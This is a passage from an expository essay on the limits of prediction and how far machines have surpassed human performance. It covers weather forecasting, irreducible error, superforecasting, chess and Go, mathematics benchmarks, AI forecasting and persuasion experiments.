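The method requires data on how the weather turned out, so these were not real forecasts. A forecaster could apply the average of all the corrections without knowing the future, but that average reduced errors by only 1 to 2%. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's faults instead of making the starting conditions more accurate. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting conditions to a different program, Pangu-Weather, its errors four days ahead fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

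Their follow-up makes this second problem look more serious. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself for each of 36 dates. This reduced errors over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. Because either correction removes most of the error, neither shows where the error came from. Both might partly be overfitting, which means matching one stretch of weather in ways that don't help predict the next. Vonich and Hakim now say that this "raises uncertainty" about their earlier reading of the 30-day result as evidence of a longer natural limit.

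The two-week limit is therefore less certain than its reputation suggests, but nobody has shown how to beat it by much with forecasts made in advance. A better mind might build a better model or get more out of existing measurements. To improve forecasts further, it would need better instruments, and if errors grow as the traditional view holds, even those would soon stop helping.

### Irreducible error

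*Irreducible error* is the error that remains in a prediction after all the available information has been used perfectly. If a radioactive atom has a 50% chance of decaying within the next hour, nobody can predict whether it will with better than 50% accuracy. Someone who hasn't seen the top card of a well-shuffled pack has at most a 1 in 52 chance of naming it, but looking at the card removes all the error. Whether an error is irreducible therefore depends on what information the forecaster has.

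Forecasting contests offer a way to measure how close people come to this limit. The Brier score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. If an event really has probability p, the best possible average score is

2p(1 − p).

That is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 for an event with a 70% chance and 0.18 for one with a 90% chance.

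Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, describes the Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as Greece leaving the European Union. The best of them, called superforecasters, had an average error score of 0.25 at the end of the first year, compared with 0.37 for the others. The superforecasters were also more accurate when predicting 300 days ahead than the others were at 100 days. Someone who had studied only the other volunteers might have thought that the error could not be reduced below 0.37.

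By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached a score of 0.07. Easier questions may explain some of this improvement, but it leaves at most 0.07 to gain on similar questions. Longer-range forecasts could have more room for improvement. The accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance three to five years out, and it isn't clear whether this is because of the forecasters' limited ability or because the events themselves are unpredictable.

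### What experts leave to improve

Sotala responds to writers who argue that the world is too unpredictable for much greater intelligence to be useful. He accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. To find where a machine could do better, he divides expertise into recognising patterns and simulating what will happen next.

Experts can be extremely good at recognising patterns. In one of Gary Klein's examples, a fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet, so the lieutenant ordered everyone out. Moments later the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in a basement he didn't know about. He couldn't explain his decision at first and attributed it to extrasensory perception. A more intelligent person could hardly have made a better decision,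 but might have worked out that there was a basement.

Simulation seems to leave more room for improvement. According to research that Sotala cites, people can usually handle only about three causes and six steps when they imagine how a situation will develop. One professor considered inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate, and predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less skilled experts named only inflation and unemployment and couldn't simulate the change. Computer models can include thousands of variables, so a machine that combined such models with an expert's judgement might predict much better. The extra variables would help only if the machine had data on them and modelled their interactions correctly, because otherwise its estimates of their effects would be guesses.

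Experts can perform poorly even when a task is predictable. Sotala cites a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges among the professions with good judgement, and stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists among those with poor judgement. The second group may face situations with no pattern to learn, or they may rarely find out whether they were right. To distinguish these explanations, we can look for a person or method that predicts better from the same information. Simple statistical formulas often predict patients' behaviour better than clinical psychologists do, so the experts in that field had not reached the limit of what could be predicted.

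### Facts that only an experiment can reveal

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain microbe, and nothing known about them suggests which. Each test takes a month. Someone who tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average, or more than 40 years.

A better experimenter would mix the compounds. If they don't interfere with each other, a test of 500 together shows which half contains the right one, a test of 250 narrows it down again, and ten tests are enough to find it. The experimenter can run all ten at once by numbering the compounds in binary and making one mixture for each digit. The first mixture contains every compound whose number has a 1 as its first digit, the second every compound with a 1 as its second digit, and so on. The ten results give the digits of the right compound's number, so the work takes one month.

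No mind could do much better given what it knows at the start. A test with two possible results can at most halve the possibilities, so nine tests can distinguish only 512 compounds. More thought can't make the microbes die faster either. Intelligence can eliminate nearly all the wasted experiments, but some experiments are still necessary.

### Limits of intelligence and other limits

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could stop an AI from becoming more capable. The examples and remedies in this table illustrate his categories.

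| What sets the ceiling | Example | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | The ten tests for 1,000 compounds | Nothing |
| Resources | The energy of one star | More energy and matter |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip | Another kind of machine |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network | Another method |
| Training data | Skills that nobody has written down | New data |
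| The starting system | An AI that gets stuck improving itself | A better start |

Only the ceiling in the first row applies to every mind. Ord says that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents, and could lose games that start unbalanced. For example, a perfect chess player who begins without a queen would probably lose to a grandmaster. Hutter's AIXI would have the same problem, even though it has the highest possible score on his scale.

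People often mistake the other five ceilings for limits of intelligence. They have usually made this mistake if more power, new data or a different method would improve the result. A single task can also have several ceilings. In weather forecasting, chaos belongs in the first row, but the shortage of measurements is a problem of data and GraphCast's faults are a problem of method.

### Choosing a different task

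An agent that can't do better at one of these tasks can often do something else instead. A farmer who can't forecast next month's rain can build a reservoir, a company that can't shorten its delivery routes can move its warehouse, and someone who can't guess the top card can look at it. A more capable mind would probably find more of these alternatives, so a list of tasks with little room for improvement doesn't show that such a mind would achieve little overall.

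Tiny advantages can also decide contests. Suppose two players start with 100 coins each and bet one coin per round until somebody has them all. If one player wins 51% of the rounds, his or her chance of taking everything is

1 / (1 + (0.49/0.51)¹⁰⁰) ≈ 98%.

Anyone who watched only a few rounds would probably think the players were equal.

This advantage depends on having many rounds and enough coins. In a single round, the better player still loses 49% of the time. If that player starts with 10 coins against an opponent's 1,000, the chance of winning everything falls to about a third. The advantage disappears if the opponent catches up. Grace imagines brilliant artificial prosecutors facing brilliant artificial defence lawyers, which leaves everything as it was. A better mind also can't enlarge a fixed prize, even if it wins the contest for it.

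Choosing another task works only if the alternative doesn't require the same missing knowledge. The reservoir is useful whenever the rain comes, but steering a storm away from a city requires predicting what each push would do, and chaos limits that prediction too. Similarly, researchers could look for an early warning sign in the blood instead of waiting ten years to see whether a drug causes harm. But unless they already understand how the harm develops, they can't trust that sign until they have followed some patients for the full ten years.

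## What happened when machines passed human level

If the best people are close to a task's ceiling, a machine that keeps improving should slow down around their level, because there is little left to gain. If it improves straight past them, they were at least as far below the ceiling as they are now behind the machine. In draughts, Marion Tinsley was already close to the ceiling, so machines had little to gain.

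A machine's clear lead over humans is better evidence than a slowdown at the human level. A slowdown may mean that human ability is near a ceiling, but progress can also stall for other reasons, such as a shortage of money or of good examples to learn from.

### Chess and Go

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess programs kept getting stronger for decades afterward, which they could hardly have done if Kasparov had been near the ceiling. Lists that rate chess programs now put the best above 3,600, while the highest rating any person has held is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. A lead of more than 700 points means odds of over 60 to 1 in the program's favor. The comparison is rough, because programs' ratings come from games against each other and they rarely play grandmasters.

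Chess programs may now be near a ceiling. The strongest ones draw almost every game against each other from the normal starting position, so organisers of computer tournaments make them start from openings that favour one side. Two programs that miss the same winning moves would also draw often, so the draws don't prove that they play perfectly. But we would expect frequent draws near a ceiling, and they appeared at ratings hundreds of points above the best human's.

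Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. The following year a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke's conclusion that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11.

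*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,185 and reports that no human has exceeded 3,900. A lead of 1,285 points means odds of about 1,600 to 1 in AlphaGo Zero's favor. Matches against people couldn't measure such odds because the people would lose every game, so the rating comes from matches between programs. Errors can build up along a chain of these matches, but they would have to be enormous to erase the lead.

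AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. Within 36 hours of one training run, it overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, and in a longer run it kept improving for weeks. Its rating rose smoothly through the human range, although a ceiling near human level would have slowed it there.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Human Go players had seemed to be on a plateau. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' moves stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program with methods similar to AlphaGo's came out. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

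Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after AlphaGo appeared. They also tried new moves more often, and those moves were more likely to be good than new moves had been before.

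A natural experiment suggests that the programs caused the improvement, rather than something else that changed at the time. Players with access to the programs improved significantly, while Korean players doing military service, who had no access, did not.

The long plateau in the Go records up to 2016 was the limit of what players had learned from each other, though at the time it could have been mistaken for the limit of the game. Players have since reached a new plateau, still far below the programs they study. A limit on what people can learn, or calculate during a game, explains this much better than a limit of Go itself. The grandmasters whom Schut and colleagues taught likewise learned only some of AlphaZero's ideas.

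### Examinations and open problems in mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of about 50 research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI. In late 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 38%. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% for the company's new flagship model.

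OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI used for the earlier scores, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro showed no sign of benefiting from this. It solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Astra took a different version of the exam. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed another 7 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). If the official answers to all 19 had been wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 60% on the old version, and successive machines stuck at that score would have seemed to be at the limit of mathematical ability.

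There is no human score to compare with Astra's 98%. No single mathematician could be expected to solve every problem, but the authors together knew all the answers. AI Impacts treats the whole human population as one performer, and by that standard the human score is 100%. A machine could be faster or cheaper, but it could not get more answers right.

Open problems avoid this difficulty, because nobody knows the answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 still open in August 2026, picking ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal.

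*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on math problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. To solve a problem, a model must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved 2 of 68 problems (3%).

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI counts solutions from anyone, with or without AI, and outside solvers didn't have to stay within $300. The result is still impressive, because every mathematician who had tried these problems had failed to solve them. The other 51 aren't evidence of a ceiling yet, because two months is a short time to work on them and many have been open for decades.

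These claims need checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom pointed out that GPT-5 had found solutions other people had already published. A Lean proof is harder to dispute, but SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The article covered ten results that OpenAI announced in August, none of which had been peer reviewed at the time.

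Epoch AI addresses the problem of matching in two ways. Bloom reviewed the statements that Epoch's software had translated into Lean, and Epoch's checker accepts only a proof of exactly the agreed statement. OpenAI also published Lean proofs in its October release, so others can repeat the check. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, said in Quanta Magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

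### A prediction that people are near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect machines to have a smaller advantage over people outside games and mathematics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they attribute machines' large lead at chess to speed, but they think few real tasks depend on very fast calculation. They expect forecasting and persuasion to have a high irreducible error, which no amount of skill can remove, and they think "human performance is essentially near that limit".

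They therefore predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

These conditions matter because a machine could beat every individual expert and still be no better than a team with good software. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they haven't decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience, which makes "meaningfully" hard to define. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that both predictions are failing.

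### Forecasting

In February 2026 professional forecasters still led AI. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting contests, projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with humans third and fourth.

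*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) calls such wins "exhibition results". The forecaster who wrote it works with Preseen, which makes one of the competing AIs, so he has no obvious reason to play the wins down. He also explains that parity on ForecastBench means the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Final rankings in a forecasting contest can be misleading. Suppose every question concerns an event with a 70% chance. One forecaster always correctly says 70%, and another always says 60%. In a contest of 50 such questions, the second forecaster will get the better Brier score about 22% of the time. It would take about 340 questions to show with reasonable confidence that the first forecaster is better.

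Profits can also be misleading evidence of skill. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. At fair odds, a gambler with no skill has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that. But Kalshi has far more than 55,000 customers, so a few could have been that lucky.

The AI forecasters' main advantage appears to be thoroughness. Telling the Future describes an AI that read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take the writer a week. This suggests that some human forecasting error comes from a lack of time to read, and is therefore reducible.

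Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction holds for now, because matching the best people is not the same as meaningfully outperforming them. By November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* judged that AI equalled or beat top human performance on ordinary forecasting questions. The next year or two will be more informative. If AI's scores level off near those of superforecasters while its makers keep improving it, people are probably near the limit for forecasting.

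### Persuasion

The best evidence about persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy, such as one on taxation or health, from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI that argued for the policy, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how much each group of persuaders shifted these ratings, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

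| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average.

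The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. So the AI's advantage came mostly from speed and volume. Narayanan and Kapoor correctly identified slowness as people's main weakness, though they underestimated how much it would matter here.

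Writing more words let the AI make more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when it was slowed down. The total number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did. Part of the room to improve at persuasion may therefore come from people being unable to check what they read.

The size of the lead also depends on when we measure it. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the participants who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

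In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence. Donating is real behaviour, but it is hardly an act against self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity voluntarily.

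| Condition in the predictions | What the tests covered |
|---|---|
| Trained forecasters | Yes, including superforecasters |
| Teams of forecasters with tools | Only in part. ForecastBench began with the pooled forecasts of a group of superforecasters as its human standard, and many top forecasters already use AI |
| Elections | At least one Metaculus Cup question, mixed in with other subjects |
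| Trained persuaders | Yes, debaters and canvassers |
| Teams of persuaders with tools | No. Each worked alone and could not paste in text |
| Acts against self-interest | At most, giving away part of £1 |

The experiments therefore count against the general claim that trained people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in writing and between strangers. The narrower prediction about self-interest is still untested. Hackenburg and colleagues leave decisions with higher stakes, such as how people vote, to future work.

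### The 100% mark

A graph of test scores has to flatten at 100%, however much the machine improves. Narayanan and Kapoor compare solved benchmarks to "false summits", which mountaineers mistake for the top until they get there. They use the comparison to warn against exaggerating AI's progress, but a full score can also hide progress. On FrontierMath, a machine that barely solved every problem and one that solved them all in a minute would both score 100%. Elo ratings have no maximum, which is one reason machines' clearest leads over people come from games.

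When a machine's scores stop rising, we can check whether it has reached its limit by measuring something else or by giving it harder questions. If the time, cost or number of attempts it needs is still falling, it is still improving. Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems within the same month, so its FrontierMath score was near the maximum because the test lacked harder questions.

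### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with another.

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long sessions to fit in the model's memory. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", far more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

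A reader who saw only the 62.7% might think AI was stuck below human level, while the 99.9% alone might suggest it had nothing left to learn. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes a similar mistake in many reports, which compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored using the Standard harness. Changing Astra's harness in the same way would have accounted for much of the apparent jump. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown how much Sol's score depended on the set-up.

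ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models because it puts every company's model under the same conditions. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

The comparison also depends on which people were tested. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level was the median number of moves among the players who finished. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra therefore beat typical players, but headroom is measured from the best players, and a skilled puzzle-solver might have matched Astra.

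### Learning from human examples

A machine that learns only by copying people can stop improving near their level, even if much better performance is possible. Training that rewards it for predicting an expert's next move rewards it just as much when that move is a mistake.

Copying many people can produce a small gain. Suppose three players each have to choose between two moves and independently pick the better one 70% of the time. A program that copies the majority will be right

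0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

of the time. But if all three share a bad habit, the program will copy that too. Ke Jie's remark suggests that Go players had many such habits in common.

*The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT* recounts that the first AlphaGo began with records of expert games. It then passed human players by practising against itself. To compare the two ways of learning, AlphaGo Zero's designers trained one network to predict experts' moves and another by self-play alone. The first network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the second beat it at Go within a day of training.

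GPT-6 Astra is a large language model, a program that first learns to predict text, most of it written by people, so a plateau at human level would not be surprising. Developers now train such models further on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming, so a model can be rewarded for a method that nobody has used before. If only a human can judge the work, as with a philosophy essay, the model may stop improving once the judge can't tell which of two good pieces of work is better.

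If a machine stops improving at human level, that is stronger evidence of a ceiling when it learned from results than when it learned from human examples. Forecasting is a useful case because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened.

### Superiority on chosen tasks

A program can be far better than people at a game and still make mistakes that a person would easily avoid. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any professional. The attacking program learned to surround KataGo's stones in a pattern that KataGo misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur who would normally have had no chance, then used the trick without a computer's help and won 14 of 15 games. KataGo was still far better than people in ordinary games.

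The record of machine victories is also as selective as the list of skyscrapers, bulldozers and aeroplanes. Chess games, Lean proofs and forecasts all have clear results, which makes them easy to score and train on. Work without clear results might have just as much room for improvement beyond human level, but it would be harder to train a machine to do it.

Most questions in forecasting contests ask whether something will happen, but a government considering a policy needs to know what will happen if it goes ahead, compared with what will happen if it doesn't. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions of this kind.
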